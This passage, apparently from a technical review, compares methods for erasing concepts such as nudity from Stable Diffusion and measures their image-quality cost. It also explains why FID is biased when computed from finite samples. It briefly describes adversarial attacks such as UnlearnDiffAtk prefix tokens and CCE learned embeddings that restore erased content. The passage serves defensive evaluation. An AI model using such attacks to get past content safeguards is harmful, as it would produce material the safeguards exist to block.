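Another explanation is that robustness training has to change the model's response to a wider range of inputs, some of which are close to ordinary prompts. In *AEGIS*, erasing the word "nudity" with ESD changed the model's noise predictions considerably for "naked", but much less for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". *AEGIS* suggests that training on a single word can remove these less closely related words only by changing the weights drastically, which also disrupts everything else.

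If this is right, removing broad concepts should reduce image quality more than removing narrow ones, and AdvUnlearn's results fit. FID rose by 2.64 for nudity, 0.26 for Van Gogh's style, and 0.56 to 1.36 for four kinds of object. Removing nudity also required changing more layers of the text encoder, while one layer was enough for styles and objects. But the penalty was weaker for nudity, with a γ of 0.3 rather than 0.5, so weaker protection of ordinary images may explain some of the difference.

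Yin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with their own method, S-GRACE. It trains the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 on several adversarial embeddings at a time. One part of its loss moves them away from the erased concept. A second part keeps them fairly close to their original meaning, so that the model replaces the concept with something related. A third part holds 16 clean prompts in place. For nudity, with 30,000 COCO captions as the quality test, changing these parts gave:

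| Version of S-GRACE | ASR | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 100% | 31.34 | 14.05 |
| Full method, 8 adversarial embeddings | 12.68% | 29.44 | 15.01 |
| 16 adversarial embeddings | 11.97% | 29.21 | 15.96 |
| No protection for clean prompts | 0% | 16.70 | 87.27 |
| No limit on what replaces the concept | 0% | 16.04 | 91.12 |
| Search without guidance from the concept's meaning | 73.94% | 31.23 | 13.36 |
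| Search with too much of that guidance | 37.32% | 30.97 | 11.98 |

Doubling the number of adversarial embeddings raised FID by 0.95. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the extra embeddings covering more of the concept and distorting more of what surrounds it. The doubling lowered the attack success rate for nudity only from 12.68% to 11.97%, a difference of one image across the 142 prompts tested.

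Some of the 0.95-point rise in FID may not reflect real damage, though. The last version in the table beat the base model's FID by 2.07 points despite a lower CLIP score, much as UCE beat it after erasing Van Gogh. If FID can improve by two points when we would expect it to get worse, a one-point rise only modestly supports the idea that a wider region does more harm.

### Nothing to protect other content

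The largest effects by far come from removing the part of the loss that limits changes to the model's output on clean prompts. Without it, S-GRACE's FID rose from 15.01 to 87.27 and its CLIP score fell to almost half the base model's. ASR fell to zero, but only because the model was ruined. AdvUnlearn's FID in the UNet was also worse without such a penalty, at 26.48 compared with 19.88 with it.

Missing protection only partly explains the damage. Plain ESD in the UNet has no retain penalty, yet its FID was only 1.48 points worse than the base model's. Protection seems to become essential when something else makes training more destructive, such as adversarial prompts or changes to the text encoder, which processes every prompt. Protecting clean prompts also wasn't enough for S-GRACE. When Yin and colleagues kept that protection but stopped limiting what could replace the concept, the model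 collapsed just as badly.

Shared weights make damage possible, and whether the training includes protection for ordinary images largely determines if that damage is mild or severe. There is less evidence that adversarial prompts do harm by covering a wider region. These explanations are compatible, and all of them suggest that the loss depends on how the model is trained as well as on how robust it becomes.

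### Can better protection remove the tradeoff?

Many researchers argue that the tradeoff comes partly from protecting the wrong concepts. Bui and colleagues found that neutral prompts such as "a photo", which earlier methods often protected, are not especially sensitive to erasure, so protecting them does little for the concepts that erasure is more likely to damage. When they erased garbage trucks, protecting "road" preserved other concepts better than protecting an empty prompt did, and protecting "person" helped in the same way when they erased nudity.

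Their method, adversarial preservation, finds the concepts to protect automatically. Its objective is:

minimize over θ, maximize over a: ||ε_θ(c) − ε₀(n)||² + λ × ||ε_θ(a) − ε₀(a)||²

The first term makes the concept c produce the same prediction as a neutral prompt n. The second resembles AdvUnlearn's penalty, with λ in place of γ, but a is the ordinary concept that the training is currently damaging most. Before every update, the method searches for that concept, which the update then tries to restore. The search is adversarial because it looks for the worst case, but that is a damaged ordinary concept rather than a way to bring back the erased one. At first the researchers let the search range over all embeddings, but it soon drifted to plain backgrounds in the object's colors, so they had to restrict it to a vocabulary of real words.

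For nudity, the method improved on ESD in both erasure and image quality. Its FID on 30,000 COCO captions was 15.52, compared with 17.14 for ESD. On a set of 4,703 inappropriate prompts, 3.64% of its images showed exposed body parts, compared with 5.32% for ESD and 16.7% for the base model. The method preserved other content less well when it erased five of ten object classes at once. A classifier recognized the remaining five classes in 55.2% of their images, which was higher than for any competing method but well below the base model's 78.0%.

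Those prompts were inappropriate but not adversarial, and Bui and colleagues' main results include no ASR under attack. This omission matters because they advise protecting the concept's neighbors, whereas Zhang and colleagues made their model much more robust by screening neighbors out of AdvUnlearn's retain set. It is unclear whether training can protect "person" without leaving attackers a way to generate nudity.

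S-GRACE suggests that choosing the protected prompts carefully can partly avoid the trade-off between robustness and image quality. Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for words that often appear with the erased concept but are unrelated to it, and used these as the protected prompts. In their tests, S-GRACE had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.68%, making it more robust than AdvUnlearn at almost the same FID. This robustness depended on the choice of words, since ASR rose to 23.94% when a smaller language model, Llama-3, supplied them, while FID and CLIP score hardly changed.

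*AEGIS*, by contrast, uses no retain prompts. It argues that a small retain set can't represent the huge dataset Stable Diffusion was trained on, and that the prompts may teach the model the erased concept again. Instead, it penalizes any change to the weights. Bui and colleagues had criticized earlier weight penalties for leaving the tradeoff unsolved, since they treat all changes alike, whether or not they affect anything important. But in *AEGIS*, replacing the weight penalty with COCO retain prompts made both FID and ASR slightly worse, raising FID from 17.43 to 18.15 and ASR from 8.45% to 9.93%.

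*AEGIS* also combines the two goals differently. When they conflict, it removes the part of the erasure update that would move the weights directly away from the base model. It removes little at first and more as training goes on. Without this step, FID was 19.84 and ASR was 26.24%, so the step improved both quality and robustness. This is good evidence that some of the tradeoff comes from poor training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

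Methods from the second half of 2026 continue in both directions. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* attributes much of the tradeoff to fixed lists of concepts to erase and keep, which people or language models write in advance. Its method instead queries the image generator to find the concepts nearest to the erased one, and needs no training. Farashah and colleagues still train the text encoder but avoid AdvUnlearn's repeated search, which they say degrades image quality. Their training takes 5 seconds, and on Stable Diffusion v1.4 they report better FID and CLIP scores than AdvUnlearn with similar erasure. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, however, their method erased concepts much more strongly than its competitors but had worse FID and CLIP scores.

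*VisualErase* (October 2026) makes the boldest claim. Its method trains on pairs of images and uses a separate component to preserve general image generation. It reports zero or near-zero recovery of erased styles, celebrities and nudity under seven attacks, with strong image quality. The paper is recent, so other groups have had little time to check these results.

Better methods have weakened the trade-off between robustness and image quality seen in AdvUnlearn's first experiments. But it often reappears when researchers adjust a single method. For example, when *AEGIS* applied its protection at full strength from the start of training, FID improved from 17.43 to 17.31, but the attack success rate rose from 8.45% to 14.08%.

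## How much quality loss have published tests found?

Tests of robustness training against nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.4 have found anything from no measurable loss to a rise of about 4 points in FID and a drop of about 2 points in CLIP score (on the 100-point scale). The loss is usually smaller when the training targets a single artist or object. Most of these figures come from a few papers. Zhang and colleagues compared AdvUnlearn with other erasure methods on 10,000 COCO captions. In *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested many of the same methods, and their own method ReCARE, on 30,000 captions. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) also used 30,000 captions, mainly to test a defence that doesn't change the model's weights.

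These are the results for nudity, as changes from each paper's own base model, for defences that change the model itself:

| Tested by | Model | Defence | Images | FID change | CLIP change | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.4 | UCE (erasure only) | 10,000 | +0.40 | −0.2 | 79.58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.4 | ESD (erasure only) | 10,000 | +1.48 | −0.9 | 73.24% |
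| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.4 | SalUn (erasure only) | 10,000 | +16.92 | −2.4 | 11.27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.4 | ScissorHands (erasure only) | 10,000 | +111.83 | −7.6 | 7.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.4 | EraseDiff (erasure only) | 10,000 | +216.61 | −13.1 | 2.11% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.4 | AdvUnlearn (robustness training) | 10,000 | +2.64 | −2.1 | 21.13% |
| Zhang and colleagues | SD v1.5 | AdvUnlearn encoder, transferred | 10,000 | +2.41 | −2.2 | 16.20% |
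| Zhang and colleagues | DreamShaper | AdvUnlearn encoder, transferred | 10,000 | +4.39 | −1.7 | 61.27% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Protogen | AdvUnlearn encoder, transferred | 10,000 | +3.84 | −1.6 | 42.96% |
| Kim and colleagues | SD v1.4 | AdvUnlearn (robustness training) | 30,000 | +1.41 | −2.1 | 1.23% |
| Kim and colleagues | SD v1.4 | STEREO (robustness training) | 30,000 | +3.71 | −2.3 | 0% |
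| Kim and colleagues | SD v1.4 | ReCARE (robustness training) | 30,000 | −0.27 | −0.8 | 0% |
| Tu and colleagues | SD v1.4 | Receler (robustness training) | 30,000 | +0.06 | −0.3 | not given |

The attack success rates are for UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that searches for a few extra tokens to put in front of a prompt. They aren't comparable across papers, even though the attack is the same. The base model's rate was 100% on Zhang and colleagues' prompts but 39.51% on Kim and colleagues'.

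### AdvUnlearn and its competitors

In Zhang and colleagues' nudity test, UCE and ESD lost less quality than AdvUnlearn, but most attacks on them succeeded. ScissorHands and EraseDiff resisted attacks better than AdvUnlearn only because their image quality had collapsed. The closest competitor was SalUn, which fine-tunes only the weights identified as most relevant to the concept. Attacks on it succeeded about half as often as attacks on AdvUnlearn, but its FID rose more than six times as much.

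Zhang and colleagues call AdvUnlearn's FID and CLIP score both "significantly better" than SalUn's. That is fair for FID, since AdvUnlearn's images were much more realistic or varied. But the CLIP scores were 0.290 for AdvUnlearn and 0.287 for SalUn, so AdvUnlearn's images matched their prompts hardly any better. For users who care mainly about prompt matching, AdvUnlearn's quality loss from removing nudity is substantial.

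Narrower concepts cost much less. Here are AdvUnlearn and ESD on one artist and four ImageNet classes (a tench is a kind of fish), again from Zhang and colleagues:

| Concept | AdvUnlearn: FID change | CLIP change | ASR | ESD: FID change | CLIP change | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | +0.26 | −0.3 | 2% | +2.01 | −0.7 | 36% |
| Tench | +0.56 | −0.4 | 4% | +1.42 | −1.0 | 48% |
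| Parachute | +1.08 | −0.5 | 14% | +4.70 | −1.2 | 58% |
| Garbage truck | +1.22 | −0.6 | 8% | +8.11 | −2.1 | 26% |
| Church | +1.36 | −0.6 | 6% | +4.25 | −1.1 | 60% |

AdvUnlearn's lead over ESD for Van Gogh thus extends to all four objects, on every score. A robust model can therefore lose less quality than one made with a popular method that hardly resists attacks. But AdvUnlearn also trains a different part of the model and has a penalty that protects ordinary prompts, and ESD might do better with the same advantages, so robustness training may still reduce quality.

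The concept being erased can affect quality more than the method does. EraseDiff ruined the model when erasing nudity, but when it erased tench, FID rose by only 0.43, with an attack success rate of 16%. ScissorHands did serious damage every time, with its smallest rise in FID, 38 points, coming from erasing parachutes. A method's result on one concept is therefore a poor guide to the damage it will do when erasing another.

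Besides v1.5, Zhang and colleagues put the encoder they had trained against nudity into DreamShaper and Protogen, customized models that differ more from v1.4. In these models, it raised FID by about 19%, compared with 16% in v1.4, and stopped far fewer attacks. CLIP score fell slightly less than in v1.4. Zhang and colleagues say these transfers did not significantly sacrifice utility, which seems generous given the rise in FID and the much weaker protection.

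### Scores better than the base model's

Six of the 42 erased models in Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons on v1.4 had a better FID than the base model. One was UCE's Van Gogh model. Another was made with FMN, an erasure method without robustness training, to erase garbage trucks. Its FID was 16.14, compared with 16.70 for the base model. Its CLIP score fell slightly, from 0.311 to 0.308, and every attack on it still succeeded, so the edit had evidently not done much.

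One explanation is chance, since FID varies somewhat with the random seeds. The other is that an edit sometimes happens to shift the model's pictures toward COCO's photographs.

Kim and colleagues' results support the second explanation, at least for the larger differences. They made 30 models by erasing nudity, Van Gogh's style and tench with various methods. Nineteen of these models had a better FID than the base model's 14.12. After erasing nudity, a method called AGE scored 11.25, an apparent improvement of 2.87 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a difference with 30,000 images. CLIP score got worse in 15 of the 19 models.

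After MACE erased Van Gogh's style, the model's FID improved by 1.52 points, but its CLIP score fell by 2.7 points, the largest drop among the eleven methods tested on that style. Kim and colleagues also asked each model for pictures of stars, which often appear in Van Gogh's paintings, and used CLIP to choose the best label for each image from "stars" and 80 unrelated objects. CLIP chose "stars" for 89% of the base model's images but only 5% of MACE's. FID may not have reflected this loss because it compares a model's images with COCO's photographs, which show everyday scenes and probably contain few stars.

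The six scores that beat the base in Zhang and colleagues' test did so by 0.05 to 0.56 points, so a half-point rise in FID should carry as little weight as a half-point fall. AdvUnlearn's losses for Van Gogh and for tench (0.56) are within this range, so FID doesn't establish that the model got worse in those two cases. Its loss for nudity (2.64) is well outside the range. But a small rise in FID doesn't prove that the damage is small, because a shift toward the photographs could also offset real damage in the score.

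### What re-tests found

Kim and colleagues tested five of the methods that Zhang and colleagues had used for nudity. A third group, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, tested them too, but measured only CLIP score, on 200 COCO captions. The changes from each group's base model were:

| Method | FID: Zhang and colleagues | FID: Kim and colleagues | CLIP: Zhang and colleagues | CLIP: Kim and colleagues | CLIP: Li and colleagues |
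|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | +0.16 | −0.17 | −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| UCE | +0.40 | +0.19 | −0.2 | −0.19 | +0.05 |
| SPM | +0.78 | +0.50 | −0.1 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| ESD | +1.48 | −0.37 | −0.9 | −0.91 | −0.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | +2.64 | +1.41 | −2.1 | −2.11 | −2.10 |

All three groups found that AdvUnlearn lowered CLIP score by 2.1 points, even though Li and colleagues' base score was 25.75 and the other two groups' was about 31. This agreement is good evidence that the loss is real. We probably can't infer from it how much the loss would vary if someone trained AdvUnlearn again, because Li and colleagues used published weights where they could, and the other re-test may have done the same.

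The two groups' FID results agree much less well. AdvUnlearn has the largest rise of the five in both columns, but its rise in the second is only about half as large. ESD goes from a loss of 1.48 points in the first column to a gain of 0.37 in the second. The groups used different numbers of captions, and perhaps different settings or variants of ESD. For narrow concepts, the direction of AdvUnlearn's FID change is also unstable. When AdvUnlearn was used to erase Van Gogh, Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of 0.26, while Kim and colleagues measured an improvement of 0.08. Both groups found that CLIP score fell by 0.3 points.

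Results vary between research groups even more for robustness than for quality. CCE is an attack that learns a new embedding from pictures of the erased concept. Its success rate against AdvUnlearn's tench model was 24% in Zhang and colleagues' test and 95.2% in Kim and colleagues'. Researchers therefore disagree about how much robustness AdvUnlearn provides as well as how much it reduces quality.

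STEREO trains against CCE's kind of attack directly. It repeatedly looks for embeddings that still bring back the concept, then uses them together to work out which direction to push the model in. In Kim and colleagues' test, CCE succeeded against it only 3.6% of the time for tench and 19.55% for nudity, compared with 65.45% for AdvUnlearn on nudity. The loss in quality was also larger:

- FID rose by 3.71 for nudity, 4.05 for Van Gogh and 1.75 for tench.
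- CLIP score fell by 2.3, 0.9 and 1.6 points respectively.

Erasing a single painter's style raised STEREO's FID more than erasing nudity did, whereas erasing nudity raised AdvUnlearn's FID more. Unlike AdvUnlearn's quality loss, STEREO's didn't replicate closely. Li and colleagues found smaller losses for STEREO, with CLIP score falling by 0.9 points for nudity and 0.5 for tench.

Kim and colleagues' method, ReCARE, borrows STEREO's search for embeddings but protects words that often appear with the erased concept, such as "person" for nudity. It resisted CCE better than STEREO did for nudity and tench, but slightly worse for Van Gogh. FID improved by 0.27 for nudity but worsened by 0.20 for tench and 2.12 for Van Gogh. If these results hold up, most of STEREO's quality loss is avoidable. But they come from ReCARE's designers, and the gain for nudity is small enough that it may be noise.

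Receler has the smallest reported loss of any robustness-trained method here, with FID rising by 0.06 and CLIP score falling by 0.3 points. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small modules, called adapters, to the denoising network. It trains these adapters with adversarial prompts and limits their effect to the parts of the image that show the concept. The number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected in images generated from 4,703 inappropriate prompts fell from 743 to 115. Those prompts weren't adversarial, so the count doesn't measure how well Receler resists attacks. Tu and colleagues took these figures from earlier papers without rerunning the test, so small differences in set-up could easily account for the 0.06 change in FID.

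### Defences that work only during generation

Some defences leave the model as it is and intervene each time it makes a picture. They involve no robustness training, so their losses belong in a separate comparison. Tu and colleagues report three of them for sexual content on v1.4, with 30,000 COCO captions:

| Defence | What it changes | FID change | CLIP change | Exposed body parts detected (base: 743) |
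|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, medium setting | the guidance | +2.30 | −0.4 | 212 |
| SEOT | the encoded prompt | 0.00 | 0.0 | 316 |
| CE-SDWV | the encoded prompt | −0.38 | −0.5 | 84 |

The body-part counts come from ordinarily worded prompts, so they are not attack success rates. SEOT's scores match the base model's to two decimal places. Any change to the 30,000 pictures would almost certainly have moved at least one of the two scores slightly. SEOT may have had no effect on pictures generated from COCO captions, or someone may have assumed so and copied the base model's scores.

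CE-SDWV is Tu and colleagues' own method. They had GPT-4 write words and sentences about nudity, ran them through the text encoder to get 4,769 vectors, and found the five main directions in which those vectors vary. The method removes these directions from every token of every prompt, including prompts unrelated to nudity. Because this removal on its own blurs ordinary details, the method adjusts the tokens again between denoising steps 30 and 50 to bring the noise prediction closer to what the original prompt would have given. It blocks any adjustment along the removed directions so that the nudity doesn't return.

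Without this repair step, FID was 16.89, or 2.85 points worse than the base model's. That loss is slightly larger than the one Zhang and colleagues measured for AdvUnlearn. With the repair, FID was 13.66, or 0.38 points better than the base model's. Removing nine directions instead of five cut the number of detected body parts from 84 to 62, but FID rose to 14.21 and CLIP score fell from 30.80 to 30.43. Stronger erasure therefore reduces image quality even without retraining.

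Li and colleagues found the same with SLD, which steers each denoising step away from unsafe content. For nudity on v1.4, SLD's maximum setting lowered CLIP score by 1.95 points, almost as much as AdvUnlearn's 2.10, but kept nudity out of only 58% of images from ordinary prompts about nudity, compared with 83% for AdvUnlearn. Generation-time defences don't necessarily harm ordinary images less than training does, and anyone running their own copy of the model can leave them out.

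### Training against small changes to the text

Robustness can also mean that a model still produces the right image when the prompt contains a typing error. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP's text encoders for this, including the kind Stable Diffusion uses. For each training caption, their method, LEAF, looks for a one-character change that moves the encoder's output far from the original output. It tries 50 positions, then 50 characters in the position that moved the output most. It then trains the encoder to give the altered caption the same output that the original encoder gave the correct one, so it doesn't withhold any content.

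This goal conflicts much less with image quality than erasure does, because the training target is always the original encoder's output for an ordinary caption. That target works somewhat like AdvUnlearn's retain penalty. In a test of classifying news articles by topic, the encoder's accuracy under one-character attacks rose from 44.5% to 63.3%.

But training against any one-character change cut CLIP's accuracy at recognizing ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%. The drop was much smaller when Abad Rocamora and colleagues ruled out changes that create a new English word. Changing one letter can turn "boat" into "goat", and an encoder trained to treat the two alike loses a distinction that ordinary prompts need. This resembles the idea that erasure does more harm when it covers a wider region of prompts.

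Recognizing photographs is a different task from generating them, so these figures give only a rough idea of how LEAF might affect Stable Diffusion. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report better pictures from prompts with altered characters, but that result doesn't show whether pictures from correctly typed prompts get worse.

### Results on newer models

Li and colleagues offer one of the few broad comparisons beyond v1.4. They tested erasure on both v1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD v3), which uses a transformer, for nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. Their erasure rate is the share of images from ordinary prompts about a concept in which a detector doesn't find it. Without any erasure, it averaged 14.17% on v1.4 and 31.42% on SD v3. Averages over the six concepts for the methods they tried on both models were:

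| Method | v1.4: CLIP change | v1.4: erasure rate | SD v3: CLIP change | SD v3: erasure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | −0.10 | 68.67% | −0.01 | 35.08% |
| SalUn | −0.25 | 86.67% | +0.45 | 92.75% |
| SLD, maximum setting | −1.35 | 91.75% | −0.62 | 93.42% |
| ESD | −0.76 | 86.00% | −4.01 | 95.83% |
| ConceptPrune | −0.19 | 88.17% | −10.21 | 97.75% |
| CeFlune | −1.18 | 96.83% | −0.54 | 96.83% |

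With only 200 captions, CLIP score differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. For example, UCE's Van Gogh model scored 0.47 points higher than the v1.4 base, so a modified model can beat its base on CLIP score too.

ConceptPrune, which deletes weights linked to the concept being removed, barely affected SD v1.4 but severely damaged SD v3 for all six concepts. With ESD, removing nudity from SD v3 left the score at the base model's 25.37, while removing Van Gogh lowered it to 14.54. Li and colleagues had to adapt both methods to SD v3, so the large drops may reflect a poor adaptation more than a weakness of newer models. Either way, a small loss on v1.4 does not guarantee a small loss on other models.

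Li and colleagues also tested SAeUron on v1.4. This method looks for features linked to the concept in the network's intermediate outputs. It had a perfect erasure rate for all six concepts, but its mean CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. CLIP probably gives scores of about 14 or 15 to pictures unrelated to their captions. After SAeUron erased Van Gogh's style, the detector also found no requested apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog in any image. A failure this complete could come from how Li and colleagues set up the method, so it would be unwise to judge SAeUron on this test alone.

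CeFlune, Li and colleagues' own method, looks for parts of the network that behave differently for the concept's prompt and for an empty prompt, then retrains only those parts. They report that it lowered v1.4's mean CLIP score from 25.75 to 24.57, but nearly all of that drop comes from one concept. The model with parachutes erased scored 19.58, more than 6 points below the original, while the models for the other five concepts averaged 25.57. Erasing parachutes with CeFlune therefore badly damages the model, though a user erasing churches would probably notice no loss.

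CeFlune doesn't train on adversarial prompts, but it resisted attacks about as well as STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which do. Its mean ASR over five attacks on v1.4 was 23.69%, compared with 28.09% for STEREO, 30.05% for AdvUnlearn and 52.67% for ESD. Of the three most robust methods, AdvUnlearn lost the least quality, with a mean drop in CLIP score of 0.50 points, compared with 1.01 for STEREO and 1.18 for CeFlune. AEGIS did much worse than in its own paper, with a mean ASR of 59.13% and a drop of 1.35 points in CLIP score.

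This comparison of attacks covers only v1.4, so the SD v3 results show how much quality a newer model loses after erasure, but not whether the erased models would resist an attack. Farashah and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 also suggest that strong erasure can greatly reduce quality on newer models.

Li and colleagues report that CeFlune's mean erasure rate was 93.2% on FLUX.1-dev, a transformer model from Black Forest Labs, compared with 74.6% on SDXL and 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2. Their comparison of these models measures only erasure, so it doesn't show whether FLUX still makes good pictures of ordinary things after erasure.

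## Why does FID change with the number of images?

A model's FID falls as researchers score more of its images, even though the model stays the same. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) showed this by comparing real photographs from the training and test sets of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Both sets come from the same source, so the FID between them should be close to zero. With 10,000 images it was about 8.1 and still falling. Tests of concept erasure use from 1,000 to 30,000 captions, so this effect can change their scores considerably.

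### Why a perfect model scores above zero

Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the reference images, and the model reproduces it exactly. In a sample of 100 generated images, the feature's average will typically miss 0 by about 0.1, and its estimated standard deviation will miss 1 by about 0.07. FID squares these errors, so the first adds about 0.01 to the score and the second roughly 0.005. Squared errors can't cancel, so any sampling error raises the measured FID above the perfect model's true value of 0.

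Imperfect models also score too high on average, even though some samples land closer to the reference than the model really is. Suppose the model's true mean is 1 away from the reference mean, and half of all samples put it at 0.9 and half at 1.1. FID squares this distance, giving 0.81 and 1.21, which average 1.01 instead of 1. Errors in the variance have a similar effect because FID subtracts a term based on square roots. If the true variance is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, the average estimate is correct, but the average square root is only 0.966, so FID subtracts too little. Chen and colleagues derive a general expression for this error when the features are Gaussian and the reference statistics are exact, and it is never negative.

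This systematic gap between the average score from n images and the score from unlimited images is called finite-sample bias.

### The expected score with d features

The bias is easiest to calculate when the reference is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, meaning d independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We assume that we know these values exactly, that the features of the model's images follow the same distribution, and that we score n of those images.

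The sample mean of each feature has an average squared error of 1/n. The first term of FID adds these errors across all d features, so it averages d/n.

For the second term, write the sample covariance as I + H. Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, which is the true covariance. H contains the sampling errors. Because the reference covariance is also I, the second term of FID simplifies to:

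(1 − √λ₁)² + (1 − √λ₂)² + … + (1 − √λ_d)²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance, which are the variances along its main directions. When n is much larger than d, every λ is close to 1, and √λ is approximately 1 + (λ − 1)/2. Each part of the sum is then about (λ − 1)²/4. The values λ − 1 are the eigenvalues of H, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries of H. So the second term is about a quarter of the total squared error in the covariance table.

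H has d entries on its diagonal, which are errors in the variances, and each has an average square of 2/n. The other d(d − 1) entries are errors in the covariances, with an average square of 1/n. Together they come to 2d/n + d(d − 1)/n, or d(d + 1)/n. Taking a quarter of that and adding the first term gives:

expected FID ≈ d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n)

With 10 features and 100 images, this is 10/100 + 110/400 = 0.1 + 0.275 = 0.375, so a perfect model would score about 0.375 on average. Using 200 images would halve that score. Using 20 features with 100 images would more than triple it, from 0.375 to 1.25, because the number of covariances grows with the square of the number of features.

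### Why Inception features give different values

For FID's 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the formula gives a bias of about 21. Real FID scores have a much smaller bias. Chen and colleagues tested ImageNet generators and estimated a bias of about 0.63 with the same number of images.

The main difference is that real features don't all have a variance of 1. A more general version of the formula follows from Chen and colleagues' expansion. We can first rotate the features into uncorrelated directions with variances v₁ to v_d. For a perfect model and a large n, the bias is then about:

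(1/n) × [1.5 × (sum of all v) + sum over pairs of vᵢvⱼ/(vᵢ + vⱼ)]

If every variance is 1, this gives the same result as before. Halving every variance halves the bias. Unequal variances also reduce it, because the contribution of each pair can't exceed the smaller of its two variances. For example, if one of the ten directions has a variance of 9.1 and the other nine have a variance of 0.1, the total variance is still 10, but the bias with 100 images falls from 0.375 to about 0.177. So a few directions with large variances and many with tiny ones produce much less bias than 2,048 equal directions.

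Inception features also aren't Gaussian. Bińkowski and colleagues point out that the features are never negative and that about 2% are typically exactly zero. The formula explains how the bias behaves, but we can't use it to calculate the correction for a real model.

The reference set also contributes finite-sample bias if we treat its photographs as a sample of all possible photographs. If both sets contain n images from the same Gaussian distribution, the total bias is about twice what it would be with fixed reference statistics. Most researchers treat those statistics as fixed, so only the generated images contribute to the bias.

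### Fewer images than features

A covariance matrix estimated from n images has rank at most n − 1, so it can show variation in at most n − 1 independent directions. With 2,048 features, full rank requires at least 2,049 images. For a sample of 1,000 images, the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,049 directions, however varied the model's output is.

FID then compares the reference images' variance in those directions with zero. In the ten-feature example, a sample of five images would have zero variance in at least six directions. Each adds (1 − 0)² = 1, so even a perfect model would score at least 6. The approximation above doesn't work here because it relies on every estimated variance being close to 1.

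The problem shrinks only gradually as the sample grows past 2,048 images. For 2,048 independent features with a variance of 1, a sample of 3,000 images has a full-rank covariance matrix, but by standard results on random matrices, the estimated variances along its main directions range from about 0.03 to 3.3. The error is probably smaller with real Inception features, since many directions have little variance to lose. But software will still return an ordinary-looking FID for 1,000 images, even though half the directions are missing from the covariance estimate.

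### Bias and random variation

FID also varies a little with the random seeds, but that variation averages out over repeated tests. The bias remains because tests with the same number of images tend to be off in the same direction by about the same amount.

The random variation in FID is usually much smaller than the bias. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, computed FID 50 times for each of several image generators, using 50,000 images each time. The standard deviations were about 0.04 to 0.06. The bias that Chen and colleagues estimated for the same number of images was more than ten times as large, although they tested different generators.

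Chen and colleagues also tested the usual calculation on synthetic Gaussian data with 5,000 features and a known true distance of 5. With 100,000 samples, the estimate averaged 37.86 over 50 trials, more than seven times the true distance, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Anyone who repeated the test with different random seeds would get almost the same number each time and might well trust it, but error bars from repeated runs measure only random variation and would not show that the estimate is too high.

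### Why scoring the same number of images isn't enough

The bias makes each model's score too high by an amount that depends on that model's own means and covariances, so using the same n for every model is not enough to make their scores comparable. A model with less variety tends to have a smaller bias, because less varied images produce smaller sampling errors.

Bińkowski and colleagues use this to construct a case in which the worse model gets a lower, and therefore better, expected FID. The reference has a single feature with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One model matches it perfectly, while the other has the correct mean but a standard deviation of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of images. With ten images, the second model's standard deviation is 0.9 and its true FID is 0.01, compared with 0 for the perfect model. Yet their formula gives an expected score of about 0.140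 for the flawed model and 0.155 for the perfect one.

The same effect can hide a loss without reversing the ranking. In the example with ten features and 100 images, if safety training shrinks every standard deviation by 5%, the true FID rises from 0 to 0.025. But the bias falls from about 0.3750 to 0.3515, so the expected score rises only to 0.3765. That is an increase of about 0.0015 instead of 0.025, even though both models produced the same number of images.

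Bińkowski and colleagues also built a larger example with 2,048 features, which imitate the non-negative features of the Inception network. They compared two artificial distributions with the same reference:

| | True FID | Average with 50,000 samples | Average with 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1123.0 | 1133.7 | 1128.0 |
| Second distribution | 1114.8 | 1136.2 | 1126.4 |

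The second distribution is closer to the reference, but with 50,000 samples the first scored better in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, the order was correct in all 100 trials. At the smaller size, the bias was about 11 points for the first and 21 for the second, and this gap outweighed the true difference of 8. The example shows that FID can rank two distributions wrongly every time, even when the samples are large and equal in size. But it doesn't show how often this happens, because Bińkowski and colleagues designed the distributions to demonstrate the problem, and the FIDs are far higher than those of any useful image generator.

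Chong and Forsyth independently trained two GANs with identical architectures on pictures of faces. Which GAN had the better FID depended on the number of images used to compute it. Chong and Forsyth conclude that researchers should never compare models with ordinary FID scores, even when the scores are computed from the same number of images.

That advice may be too strict when the difference between two models is large. Chen and colleagues found that, with 10,000 images, the ordinary FIDs of seven ImageNet generators were too high by 3.59 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.13 across the seven. Comparing models on the same number of images would therefore cancel most of the bias and typically leave an error of roughly 0.1 or 0.2. That error hardly matters if FID rises by 5 points, but it matters a lot for AdvUnlearn's rise of 0.26 for Van Gogh, which also comes from 10,000 images.

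A safety-trained model is a modified copy of its base, so the two may have more similar FID biases than seven unrelated generators do. Their biases should be most similar when training changes the images little, and may differ considerably when it removes much of the images' variety.

### Why no formula removes the bias completely

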